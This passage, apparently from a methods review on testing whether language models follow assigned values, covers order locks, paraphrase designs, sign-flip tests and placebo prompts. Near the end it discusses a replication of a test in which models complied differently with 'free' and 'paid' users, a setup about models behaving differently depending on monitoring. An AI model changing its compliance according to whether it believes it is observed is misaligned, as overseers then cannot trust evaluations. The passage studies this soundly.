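| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Concentration index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Concentration index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Concentration index | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

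The evidence for the Claude models is too weak to conclude that reasoning removes the lock. Opus's index jumped when the client changed, although reasoning was off before and after. In the last condition, Opus used reasoning on only 127 of 720 calls. The reading of 0.39 is seven items out of 18, close to the six expected from an indifferent model, so the API readings don't establish a lock.

A further test on Claude Opus 5 couldn't show whether reasoning removes a lock, because the model had almost no lock to begin with. Raising the effort setting increased the share of calls with reasoning from 0% to 21.8%, while the lock fraction never exceeded one item out of 18.

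The client's hidden instructions may have contributed. When Won and colleagues added a generic system prompt for an AI agent to their API calls, Opus's choice rates moved by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. The prompt also eliminated Opus's refusals, which had made up 85 of 720 answers. But it didn't reproduce the client's results, so the exact cause is unknown. The effect also differs between clients. GPT-5.5's rates moved by less than one point between OpenAI's client and the API, but by about 25 points in a third client.

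A client may put its own instructions around "You value thrift above convenience", in which case the tester measures the response to the combined prompt. This is a good reason to use the API for a compliance test. With either method, testers should report the client and its version, the system prompt, the prompt language, the reasoning setting and how much reasoning the model did. Won and colleagues argue only that a locked reading doesn't measure values, not that answers given with reasoning show the model's true values.

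### Checking a compliance test for a lock

Won and colleagues turn their diagnosis into five steps:

1. Ask every item in both orders.
2. For each item, record whether the most common letter is the same in both orders.
3. Report the lock fraction beside the concentration index.
4. Don't interpret a low index until the lock fraction, with its uncertainty, is low enough compared with the chance floor to rule out a lock. Set the tolerance in advance, because failing to detect a lock doesn't show that there isn't one.
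5. If there is a substantial lock, also report the index for the unlocked items, as a description of those items only.

On a single item the lock fraction can only be 0 or 1, so the tester has to look at the rates for the two orders and the letter counts. If the model always answers B, its balanced compliance rate is 50% whether the prompt assigns thrift, convenience or no value, so the value appears to have no effect. This result isn't evidence of obedience or disobedience, because the answers don't depend on what the options say. The same model might follow the value in a format that gets it to respond to the content.

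A partial lock is harder to recognise. Suppose a model answers B regardless of content on half its calls and chooses the thrifty option on the other half. It complies 100% of the time when "keep" is B and 50% when it is A. The average is 75%, because the lock pulls it towards 50% even though the model complies on all the remaining calls. But a model with a stance of 75% and an ordinary letter pull of 25 points would produce the same two rates, so the rates alone don't distinguish the two cases.

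The parser can also make an item look locked. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The original parser accepted any A or B in the text, so it recorded these refusals as choices and the item looked locked. When Won and colleagues counted only replies that began with an answer letter, the apparent lock disappeared. They could find the error because they had saved the full replies.

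### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another approach avoids the letters and the words "yes" and "no". In one part of Huang's study of moral dilemmas, the models received a scenario with two courses of action and gave their decision in free text. A separate judge model then classified each reply as one course, the other, or no clear commitment, and recorded refusals separately.

Two judges from different model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course of action at all. Huang also compared the decisions with the model's numerical ratings of the same dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was 0.87. The two methods therefore ordered the dilemmas similarly, but they could still differ in how strongly they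 favoured one side.

The judge is a language model and may have its own biases towards positions or labels. Huang tested for this by swapping the order of the judge's options in 2,257 cases and using neutral labels in 1,123. Neither change reversed any committed verdict. Verdicts on whether an answer was a commitment or a hedge were less reliable. In a blind check of 120 deliberately difficult cases, Huang's own classifications matched those of the two judges 87.9% and 78.3% of the time, and almost all the disagreements were about this distinction. One judge came from the same company as several of the tested models, so the judges may share some of those models' tendencies.

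In a compliance test, the judge shouldn't see the value statement or know which answer fits it. Otherwise, it might mistake a vague reply about saving money for a decision to keep the laptops. The tester should also report the uncommitted replies for each condition. Free text doesn't remove every effect of order, because the prompt still has to mention either keeping or replacing first, so the tester should swap their order here as well.

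### Subtracting an estimated bias

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can also apply the yes/no correction described earlier to other labels. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the bias from about 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly divided among the labels. They average each label's log-probability over these questions, then subtract that average from the label's log-probability on each remaining question. The label with the highest corrected value becomes the answer.

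Suppose the averages are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no", and on the laptop item the model gives −0.5 for "yes" and −1.1 for "no". Without correction, the answer is "yes". Subtracting the averages leaves −0.1 for "yes" and +0.1 for "no", so the answer becomes "no", because the model scored "yes" above "no" by less than it does on average.

The correction reduced bias in most of the tests on 12 open-weight models. The largest reported benefit was for the small Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on a set of reading questions rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. The same model's accuracy on four-option knowledge questions hardly changed.

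This method is hard to use in a value test. Companies rarely provide the necessary probabilities for hosted models. Value questions also have no correct answers, so the tester would have to estimate the bias on factual questions and hope that the estimate carried over to value questions. Bhatt and Ivanova found that such transfers usually failed. They counted a transfer as successful if it preserved at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 21.93% of transfers between datasets met this standard, and 10.42% of those between models or between prompt formats.

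Adding a value statement changes the prompt, so a correction estimated without the statement might not apply to the run with it. The method also doesn't help with a locked model. If the probabilities of A and B barely depend on the content, subtracting their averages leaves two numbers close to zero, and tiny irrelevant differences will decide the answer.

Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for order bias when a hosted model returns nothing but text. Huang's results suggest that free-text answers are another remedy, though each answer then needs a second model call.

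### Software for varying the forms

Testers don't have to program all these variations themselves. QSTN, an open-source Python package with an optional no-code interface, can randomise or reverse the order of questions and options, change the labels, introduce typing errors and paraphrase questions (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025). It can also collect open answers and classify them in a second step.

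Some of its settings need care in a compliance test. The standard reversal of a numbered scale moves the answer texts but not the numbers, so the results are ambiguous in the same way as the World Values Survey results described earlier. Kreutner and colleagues recommend putting all the questions in one prompt by default when the persona descriptions are long. In their tests with simulated survey respondents, this was much cheaper and, for the larger models, matched the distribution of human answers somewhat better. The single-item mode is the better choice for a compliance tester who wants to prevent carry-over between items.

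## Paraphrase designs and how to analyse them

A test that balances option order, labels and question direction may still use only one wording, so its result may not hold for others. A model might give the thrifty answer after "You value thrift above convenience" but not after "Saving money matters more to you than saving effort". A paraphrase design runs the same test in several wordings with the same meaning, which shows how much the result depends on the wording.

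### What the tester can reword

The laptop test has four parts that a tester could reword. The last column of this table gives changes that look like paraphrases but alter the meaning.

| Part | Original | Paraphrase | Change of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value statement | You value thrift above convenience. | Saving money matters more to you than saving effort. | You always choose the cheapest option. |
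| Task instruction | Answer with one word. | Reply using a single word. | Answer as a responsible employee would. |
| Item | Should the office keep laptops that still work? | Should the office hold on to laptops that are in working order? | Should the office keep its old laptops? |
| Option symbols | A and B | 1 and 2 | + and − |

"You always choose the cheapest option" turns a priority into a strict rule. "Responsible employee" adds a second standard, "old laptops" might be broken, and plus and minus signs suggest approval and disapproval. Kishore's (2026) tutorial on using language models as raters, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats a paraphrase that changes what the test measures as a different instrument. If compliance rises from 65% to 90% under the strict rule, the tester has learned that this model follows rules more reliably than priorities. That may be worth knowing,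 but it isn't a presentation artefact, and the average of the two rates would describe neither instruction.

Researchers disagree about whether a change of answer format counts as a paraphrase. Kishore recommends varying the format along with the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps the format fixed across paraphrases and treats it as a separate factor. Messing's approach suits a compliance test better, because answer letters can have a large effect of their own, which the tester will want to measure separately.

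### Checking that the meaning has stayed the same

Language models can write paraphrases easily, so most of the work is checking them. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol write many paraphrases of each survey question for their training data. A smaller model turned each question and paraphrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they kept a paraphrase only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.80, where 1 is the maximum. They then asked the smaller model whether the original answer options still made sense.

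They added this last check because a rewritten question can keep its meaning but no longer fit its answer options. They also gave GPT-5.6-Sol the options when it rewrote the questions, since some survey questions are fragments that are incomplete without them. Without the options, the model misread one such fragment and none of its five rewrites fitted the original answers, whereas all five fitted when it had the options.

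A similarity score is a weak check by itself. One variant Liu and colleagues kept was "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views", which no survey would use. "You value convenience above thrift" would probably also score as very similar to the laptop test's value statement, because it contains exactly the same words even though it means the opposite.

Asking people a specific question about equivalence is better. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether the two prompts in each pair required the same task. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives a stricter criterion, although a model applied it rather than people. Under this criterion, two questions are equivalent if they are interchangeable in the same context, carry the same assumptions and impose the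 same constraints.

Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before any data is collected. A tester who has already seen the results can easily find reasons why an inconvenient paraphrase wasn't equivalent. Kishore also warns against nearly identical paraphrases, since they hide the variation the design should reveal. For example, six versions that differ only in using "above", "over" or "more than" would test very little.

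### More draws or more wordings

Repeating one wording measures only sampling noise. Only different wordings can show whether an effect generalises beyond the sentence that the tester happened to write. For a single item, a simplified version of Messing's formula separates the two sources of error:

variance of the average rate = σ_w²/M + σ_s²/(M × R).

M is the number of wordings and R the number of draws from each. σ_w is the standard deviation of the true compliance rates across wordings, and σ_s² is the variance of a single draw. Extra draws per wording reduce only the variance from sampling, while extra wordings also reduce the variance from differences between wordings.

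Suppose the standard deviation of the rates across wordings is 10 percentage points and σ_s² is 0.2, which is typical for rates between 60% and 80%.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 80 draws | 80 | 11.2 points |
| 1 wording, 800 draws | 800 | 10.1 points |
| 10 wordings, 8 draws each | 80 | 5.9 points |

Taking ten times as many draws from one wording barely reduces the error and makes the result look much more precise than it is. A tester with only one wording can't estimate σ_w, so the usual calculation for 800 draws would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 10.1.

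Kishore demonstrates the same problem with simulated ratings of learners' written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. But a coefficient for how well a single rating would carry over to other prompts and models was only 0.74. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, and using four wordings raised it to 0.84. Kishore chose the size of each source of error in advance, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence about real models.

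Wording sometimes matters very little. Messing gave models a standard multiple-choice knowledge test in four wordings, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that eight of nine current models always gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about values. The ninth did so about 90% of the time and people about 85%. The researchers had excluded paraphrases that changed a question's scope or strength. But the models answered the whole set in one prompt, so they could have repeated an earlier answer. If a model strongly favoured one answer, its underlying probabilities could also have shifted without changing that answer.

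The effect of wording may also depend on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording of the prompt, while their decisions in tasks that involved a value hardly changed. Five models wrote the variants and were told to make the prompt clear, which is not quite the same as being told to preserve its meaning.

Testers still need several sampled answers from each wording to compare the wordings. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), sampling within one model and prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variation in a task about uses for plastic bottles. With only one answer from each of two wordings, much of the difference could be due to chance.

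More wordings also can't show whether the laptop answers represent thrift in general. Messing's full formula has a separate term for differences between items, which shrinks only when the tester adds items.

### Comparing artefacts with an intended effect

A 10-point shift between wordings is a serious problem if the assigned value moves compliance by 15 points, but a minor one if the value moves it by 70. Schwager and colleagues therefore varied the persona, which should change a model's answers, along with four things that should not.

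The study used five personas, including a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who puts off reviewing her finances. It worded each persona, the task instruction and each personality item in five ways, and used five sets of option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e and x1–x5). Four of the five wordings of each item came from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025). Combining every persona with every wording and symbol set gave 3,125 prompts for each item and model. The items came from the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism, and the 13 models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

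Each prompt gives a distribution of answers over five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Schwager and colleagues compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves, and add up the products. The distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose one wording gives 20% on option 3 and 80% on option 4, and another gives 50% on each. Turning the first into the second moves 30% of the probability by one step, so the distance is 0.3. If that 30% had moved to option 1 instead, it would have moved three steps, and the distance would be 0.9. A measure that ignored the order of the options would treat the two changes as equally large. For a yes/no item, the distance is the difference between the two "yes" rates.

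They then calculated how much of the variation each component explains:

R² = (SS_total − SS_within)/SS_total.

SS_total is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, divided by the number of prompts. SS_within does the same calculation inside each group of prompts that share a version of the component, such as the same instruction, and adds up the results. If answers are similar whenever the instruction is the same, SS_within is small and the instruction has a high R². The artefact share of explained variation is

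(sum of R² for the four artefact components)/(that sum + R² for the persona).

Suppose the persona has an R² of 0.20, the instruction 0.12, the symbols 0.10, the item wording 0.05 and the persona wording 0.03. The five components add up to 0.50, and the four artefact components make up 0.30 of that, so their share is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. The other half of the total variation comes from interactions between components, which the share excludes.

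The share also compares four components combined with just one, the persona. If all five had the same R², the share would be 80%. A share above 50% means that the four together explain more than the persona does, but each of them might still explain less than the persona.

### What moved the answers most

In the Big Five results, two prompts with supposedly the same meaning produced distributions that differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model. Changing the task instruction or the option symbols usually moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols.

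The persona explained more of the variation in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the artefact share exceeded 50% on some items. On the dark-trait test, the median artefact share was between 80% and 100% for most models. Schwager and colleagues suggest that the personas may have contained too little information about those traits. If so, the high share partly reflects a weak target. A compliance test that used two opposite values, such as thrift and convenience, would probably have a stronger one.

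A model that responds little to rewording may be robust, or it may not have processed the text. Llama-3.2-1B barely reacted to some components, and Schwager and colleagues conclude that it had failed to process them. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by also changing something that should affect the response.

The five instructions that Schwager and colleagues consider equivalent almost by definition differ in more than phrasing. One announces a psychological evaluation and another a personality assessment, while others mention no test. Salecha and colleagues found that announcing a personality test can change GPT-4's answers. One instruction also includes an example question, and some put the statement before the answer options while others put it after. These differences may explain part of the large instruction effect. One of the persona paraphrases also changes the meaning,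 turning a woman who procrastinates on financial reviews into one with "financial struggles".

Schwager and colleagues tested only small, open-weight models with reasoning turned off, so their results may not apply to the much larger systems that companies now deploy. They read first-token probabilities, which can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to labels. They didn't reverse the options or move the persona to another message, so the artefact share leaves out both effects. They also had no human comparison group.

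### The style of the prompt

Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different styles. In their simulation of vaccine attitudes, Huang and Lee compared a casual prompt that addressed the model as the respondent with a formal one that presented the respondent's details as a survey record. They measured how well the predictions matched individual people and how closely the overall distribution of answers matched the real one.

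These two measures can rank prompts in opposite orders. Suppose five of ten people would say "yes". One prompt predicts five "yes" answers but assigns two of them to the wrong people, so it gets the overall share right but only six of the ten individuals. Another predicts seven "yes" answers, including all five real ones. It gets eight individuals right, but its overall share is 20 points too high.

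Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question about confidence in federal vaccine oversight. Averaged over the positions of party identification, the formal style raised individual agreement by 0.046 but moved the predicted distribution 0.036 steps further from the real one. The gain in agreement came from more widely spread predictions, while the average squared error rose slightly. This was an exception, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in distribution across models, items and prompt changes were improvements. But it also appeared with two other formal wordings, so it didn't depend on a single wording.

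A follow-up experiment varied the layout of the respondent's details separately from the wording around them. On the same question, presenting the details as a list raised GPT-5.4-mini's agreement by 0.102 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.063. The formal wording changed agreement by only +0.023 and −0.014, respectively. A tester who rewrites every sentence but keeps the same layout could therefore miss the larger effect.

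Anyone who tests a value on many simulated employees faces the same choice between measures. The prompt style that best separates thrifty employees from the others could still give the wrong overall share of thrifty answers. The tester should decide which measure matters before comparing styles, and report the results for every style, not just the one that scores best.

### When one paraphrase moves everyone

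Several paraphrases create a problem for the usual statistical tests. Suppose a tester asks 50 simulated employees the laptop question with and without the value statement. The sign test counts how many employees comply more often with the statement. If the statement had no effect, about 25 should, and the probability of a result at least as extreme as 35 (the p-value) would be about 0.007. But this calculation assumes that the 50 employees are independent. They are all the same model reading the same sentences, so a phrase that happens to favour "keep" may move most of them at once.

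Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured how often this leads to false findings. They described 100 shoppers to ten Mistral and Qwen models and asked whether each shopper would be interested in a product that a customer had mentioned. They split 50 paraphrases of a sentence about buying sneakers in half and tested one half against the other, a comparison in which the right answer was "no difference".

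A valid test at the 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. In some settings, the sign test found one in more than 80% of them. With ten paraphrases on each side and five draws per paraphrase, its error rate ranged from 0% to 32% for ten shoppers and from 31% to 71% for 50, excluding one model that always answered "yes". More shoppers made the problem worse because the test became better at detecting accidental differences between the two sets of paraphrases.

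Some of these differences may have been differences in meaning. The paraphrases included requests for "running shoes" and "stylish sneakers", and a shopper could want one and not the other. A language model had validated the list. Stricter paraphrases would probably have reduced the error rate, but any remaining shared effect would still make the sign test unreliable.

Helm and Priebe describe the situation with a statistical model. For respondent i and paraphrase j of message A, the probability p_ij of answering "yes" satisfies

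log-odds(p_ij) = log-odds(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij.

Here p_i is the respondent's usual probability, u_j is a shift that the paraphrase causes in every respondent, and ε_ij is a shift specific to that respondent and paraphrase. Message B has an additional term, β, for the real difference between the messages. The two shifts have a total variance of 1/γ, and u_j accounts for a share ρ of it. If ρ is zero, paraphrases affect each respondent independently. Helm and Priebe estimated values of ρ from 0.09 to 0.48, so the shared part was substantial in most models.

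The model as printed is flawed because it gives paraphrase j of both messages the same shifts. The two probabilities would then be identical when β is zero, and the sign test would be valid. The test fails when each message's paraphrases have their own shifts, as in the two halves of the sneaker list.

### The sign-flip test

The remedy is to treat each paraphrase, instead of each respondent, as one piece of evidence. Applied to the laptop test, the permutation test that Helm and Priebe propose works as follows:

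1. Write M versions of the prompt with the value, and pair each with a version that has the same wording but lacks the value.
2. For each pair, subtract the compliance rate without the value from the rate with it, averaging over respondents, draws and balanced option orders. This gives M differences.
3. Average the differences to get the estimated effect, T.
4. Reverse the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and calculate the average for each combination.
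5. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as T, in either direction.

If the value statement has no effect, swapping the two members of a pair changes only the sign of their difference, so a positive difference is as likely as a negative one. Averaging the M differences under every combination of signs shows which averages could arise by chance. If a paraphrase shifts the results for all the employees, only one of the M differences is affected, so adding employees doesn't make the shift look like stronger evidence.

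Suppose six pairs give differences of 12, 8, 15, 3, 9 and −2 percentage points, an average of 7.5. Only four of the 64 (2⁶) possible combinations of signs give an average at least that far from zero: the observed combination, the one in which the 2 is also positive, and the reversals of both. The p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625, so one small difference in the wrong direction is enough to miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

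In the sneaker comparison with ten paraphrases, 50 shoppers and five draws, this test found a false difference in 2% to 8% of samples, close to the intended 5%.

### Why five paraphrases are too few

With M paraphrases there are 2^M combinations of signs. The observed combination always counts as being at least as extreme as itself, and so does its exact reversal, which has the same average with the opposite sign. The p-value therefore can't be smaller than

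2/2^M.

With five paraphrases, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05 however large the effect or however many answers the tester collects. With six, it is 2/64, or about 0.031. A threshold of 0.01 requires at least eight paraphrases. If one of the differences is exactly zero, which can happen when both rates are 100%, reversing its sign changes nothing and the smallest possible p-value doubles, so six paraphrases are also too few to reach 0.05.

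Some of Helm and Priebe's results conflict with this minimum. They report that the test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in up to 67% of samples with only five paraphrases. Their procedure draws random combinations of signs instead of listing them all, so an estimated p-value can occasionally fall below 0.05 by chance, but this couldn't happen in 67% of samples unless they drew very few combinations. They also state a theorem that, with enough respondents, the test will almost certainly detect a real effect for any number of paraphrases, but this can't hold at the 0.05 level for five or fewer.

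These errors weaken their direct comparison between 20 paraphrases with five draws each and five paraphrases with 20 draws each, but the recommendation to prefer extra paraphrases to extra draws still stands. Extra paraphrases average out both wording effects and sampling noise and lower the smallest possible p-value, while extra draws reduce only the sampling noise. In Helm and Priebe's simulations, the most powerful designs in nearly every setting had ten times as many paraphrases as respondents or draws.

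Kishore recommends a similar number, six to ten checked paraphrases, but in order to estimate the variation between wordings with reasonable precision. Six is the minimum for the sign-flip test, and all six differences must then point the same way to reach significance. With seven, one small difference in the wrong direction can still give a p-value of 4/128, or about 0.031.

A tester can get these benefits without crossing every version of every part. Six complete prompts, each with its own wording of the value statement, the instruction and the item, are enough for the test. But identifying which part caused a difference between prompts would require a crossed design like that of Schwager and colleagues.

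## Placebo conditions and what they add

Suppose a model keeps the laptops more often when its system message reads "You value thrift above convenience" than when it has no system message, and the result holds across balanced forms and several wordings. Something other than the value may still explain the result, because the two runs also differ in whether there is any system message, whether it addresses the model as someone with priorities, and whether the word "thrift" appears. Removing the system message removes all of these along with the value, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

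A placebo prompt resembles the value statement in length, form and position but leaves out the value. The content effect is the balanced compliance rate under the assigned value minus the balanced rate under the placebo prompt. In practice, no placebo matches the value statement in every other respect, so the size of the content effect depends on which placebo the tester chooses.

### How placebo tests work

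Social scientists use placebo tests to check whether something other than the supposed cause could explain a result. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, define them as checks for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might be present if they don't. Their example is a 2018 study in which Peisakhin and Rozenas found that Ukrainian precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties. Those precincts might have been more pro-Russian anyway, but reception of Russian sports television, which shouldn't affect votes, wasn't associated with pro-Russian voting. News reception was also unrelated to support for Russia among people with satellite television, who didn't rely on the terrestrial signal.

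Sports television is a placebo treatment, and the satellite viewers are a placebo population. Researchers can also keep the treatment and switch to a placebo outcome. In a compliance test, the placebo prompt is a placebo treatment, and a placebo item (a question whose answer the assigned value should not affect) is a placebo outcome.

A good placebo has no effect of its own, but it reproduces the flaw that the researcher is worried about. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change someone's mind. Let p₀ be the probability that the placebo test finds an effect when the study is sound, and p₁ the probability that it finds one when the study has the suspected flaw. Finding no effect multiplies the odds that the study is sound by

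(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁),

and finding an effect multiplies them by p₀/p₁. With a p₀ of 5% and a p₁ of 80%, finding no effect makes the odds almost five times better, and finding one makes them 16 times worse. If p₁ is only 15%, perhaps because the tester collected very few answers, finding no effect improves the odds by just 12%.

### Six prompts to compare with the value

These are the main comparison prompts for the laptop test, starting with the loosest match:

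| Comparison | Example | What it holds fixed | What a difference from the assigned value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | No system message | The item and its forms | The statement had some effect |
| Unrelated prose | Ocean currents carry warm water. | The presence and length of a text | More than added text was involved |
| Neutral persona | You are an office employee. | Addressing the model and giving it a role | More than having a role was involved |
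| Irrelevant value | You value punctuality above spontaneity. | The grammar, and having a priority | This priority had an effect that the other lacked |
| Shuffled content | Convenience value thrift you above. | The words | The arrangement of the words mattered |
| Opposite value | You value convenience above thrift. | The words and the grammar | The answers depend on which value comes first in priority |

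A placebo that more closely matches the real instruction rules out more alternative explanations, but it is also more likely to affect the answer itself. A placebo about an office employee could do so because such an employee might plausibly care about the budget, whereas "Ocean currents carry warm water" has nothing to do with offices.

### Why added text is not neutral

Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, measured how much unrelated text changes a model's choices. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model's written description of itself can make another model choose as the first does. Ten models chose between pairs of short options on 110 items, such as a rounded or an exact figure for a headline. They asked every item in both orders and compared runs using a fidelity score, which is one minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence measures how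 far apart two distributions are. The score is 1 if two runs have identical answer distributions on every item and 0 if they give opposite answers with certainty on every item.

The reference run used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." This table shows how closely the models' answers matched their own reference answers when the system prompt changed. The prose and the descriptions were all nominally 500 words long.

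| System prompt | Fidelity to the reference run |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | 0.979 |
| None | 0.960 |
| Prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| Prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.918 |

The repeated run shows how much the score falls from sampling alone, so 0.979 is the practical maximum. Removing one generic sentence changed the answers about as much as replacing it with 529 words on ocean currents. Omitting the text therefore has its own effect, so a tester shouldn't treat it as a neutral baseline.

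The drop from 0.979 was 0.061 for the model's own description and 0.025 to 0.036 for the unrelated prose. Without the prose condition, a reader would probably have attributed the whole 0.061 drop to the description's content. At 100 words, the shortest length tested, self-descriptions didn't change the answers detectably more than unrelated prose did.

Babu and colleagues sensibly used prose in two styles, in case the mood of one passage mattered, and checked that neither contained opinions, values or anything covered by the items. But the prose lacked the first-person voice and the instructions found in many self-descriptions, so the remaining difference can't be attributed to the descriptions' content alone.

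Unrelated text can also move answers in a consistent direction. When a model read such text, its choice rates moved 11% of the way towards those of other models. Reading the other model's description of itself raised this only to 18%. One explanation the researchers consider, but don't establish, is that any disturbance pulls extreme rates towards the middle. If so, added text will seem to produce obedience whenever the answer that counts as obeying starts out rare. A model that keeps the laptops 10% of the time might keep them more often after reading about ocean currents, and one that keeps them 95% of the time might do so less often.

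Researchers should also pair a placebo with a positive control, a text that ought to have a large effect if the test works. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words. One favoured caution and human oversight, another autonomy and taking risks for benefit, and the third the greatest total welfare. Under these policies, models' fidelity to their own reference answers fell to between 0.64 and 0.84. When other models received the same policy, their answers moved 0.198 closer to the first model's answers under that policy. Ordinary self-descriptions produced no detectable gain on the same items (−0.010).

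Since the policies worked, the self-descriptions can't have failed merely because models ignore their system prompts. Moving the descriptions to the user message produced no clear gain, so placement doesn't explain the failure either. For the laptop item, "You always choose the cheapest option" would be a good positive control, though it paraphrases the value poorly. If even that sentence doesn't change the answers, the problem is probably in the item or the parser.

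### Neutral personas and irrelevant values

A neutral persona controls for the effect of giving the model a role, but it is hard to find a role with no values attached. An office employee may follow company policy on costs, and a "helpful assistant" may favour whatever is easiest for the user. Using many versions of the neutral persona makes the results depend less on any one of them. Babu and colleagues describe a study in which Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases did, so sensitivity to wording couldn't account for all of the personas' effect.

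A placebo statement about an irrelevant value, such as punctuality, is a closer match because it also gives the model a priority. Suppose any statement of the form "You value X above Y" makes a model give more responsible-sounding answers. Balanced forms don't cancel this tendency, but the punctuality statement should produce it too, so subtracting the punctuality rate from the thrift rate would remove it.

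This comparison fails if the model associates the supposedly irrelevant value with the item. A punctual person may seem careful, and a careful person may seem likely to keep a working laptop. The punctuality statement would then raise compliance because of its content, and subtracting its effect would understate the effect of thrift. Testing several irrelevant values, some associated with carefulness and some with carelessness, would give the tester a range instead of one questionable number.

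### Shuffled and opposite content

Testers can shuffle either the words within a text or the assignment of texts to cases. Shuffling the words preserves the vocabulary, so it can show whether a word such as "thrift" is enough to change the answer. But a capable model may work out the original sentence or respond to the prompt being nonsense. Shuffling the assignments avoids both problems. In a simulation of many employees with different values, each employee could receive a colleague's value statement, which is still a normal sentence.

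Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used this second kind of shuffling. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then gave the model 32 questions and answers about the life of a historical figure, without naming the person. They measured a "protection gap", which is how much better the probe scores held up for false claims the figure would have believed than for false claims the figure would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would have believed the false claim that light travels through an invisible aether.

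The controls replaced the biography with facts about the other figures in the study or with neutral encyclopedia facts. The gaps are averages over 15 personas, in units of the probe's score:

| Text before the claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the right person | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts about other people in the study | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Text copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
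| Wikipedia-style facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

In Llama, facts about the wrong people produced three-quarters of the effect, probably because those people were also historical figures, as the right person was. The main text's claim that the controls "do not reproduce the effect" fits Qwen but is too strong for Llama. The effect of the right person's facts was 0.21 larger than that of other people's facts and about 0.5 larger than that of encyclopedia facts. Both differences are legitimate content effects, but the first measures how much the particular person matters, and the second measures how much it matters to have a relevant biography at all. These are internal scores, so they don't show how much the model's answers would have changed.

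A statement of the opposite value is the closest match in wording to the original statement. If both statements make a model more agreeable by the same amount, subtracting one compliance rate from the other removes that effect. The comparison still needs a placebo as a baseline. For example, without one, a large difference in compliance between a thrift statement and a convenience statement could mean that the model follows both values, or that it follows convenience and ignores thrift.

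The placebo should also match any pattern in how the text presents choices. In one condition of the Quine Test, the prompt listed a model's earlier choices and always named the chosen option first. Models given 30 such examples then picked the first option on new questions 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%. Randomising the order within the examples brought this back to about 51%. If a tester conveys thrift through examples of thrifty choices ordered this way, a placebo of ordinary prose would not reproduce the order effect, so the tester would mistake that effect for thrift.

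### Replacing the labels

The wording of two conditions' labels can produce an effect that a tester attributes to the information in the prompt about those conditions. One published test labeled users "free" or "paid" and compared how often a model complied with the same requests. The prompt explained that the developer treated the two groups' conversations differently, and the original interpretation was that the model might be taking this difference into account. If so, other labels should produce about the same effect, as long as the prompt still explains what they stand for.

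A 2026 replication tested this by replacing the labels with meaningless ones. For all but the smallest model, it also tested a version that kept the original labels but removed the explanation. The table gives the compliance rate for the "free" group, or its equivalent, minus the rate for the "paid" group, in percentage points.

| Version of the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large 3 |
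|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, with the explanation | 53 | 16 | 8 |
| XX and YY, with the explanation | 15 | 14 | 44 |
| Original labels, without the explanation | – | −10 | −32 |

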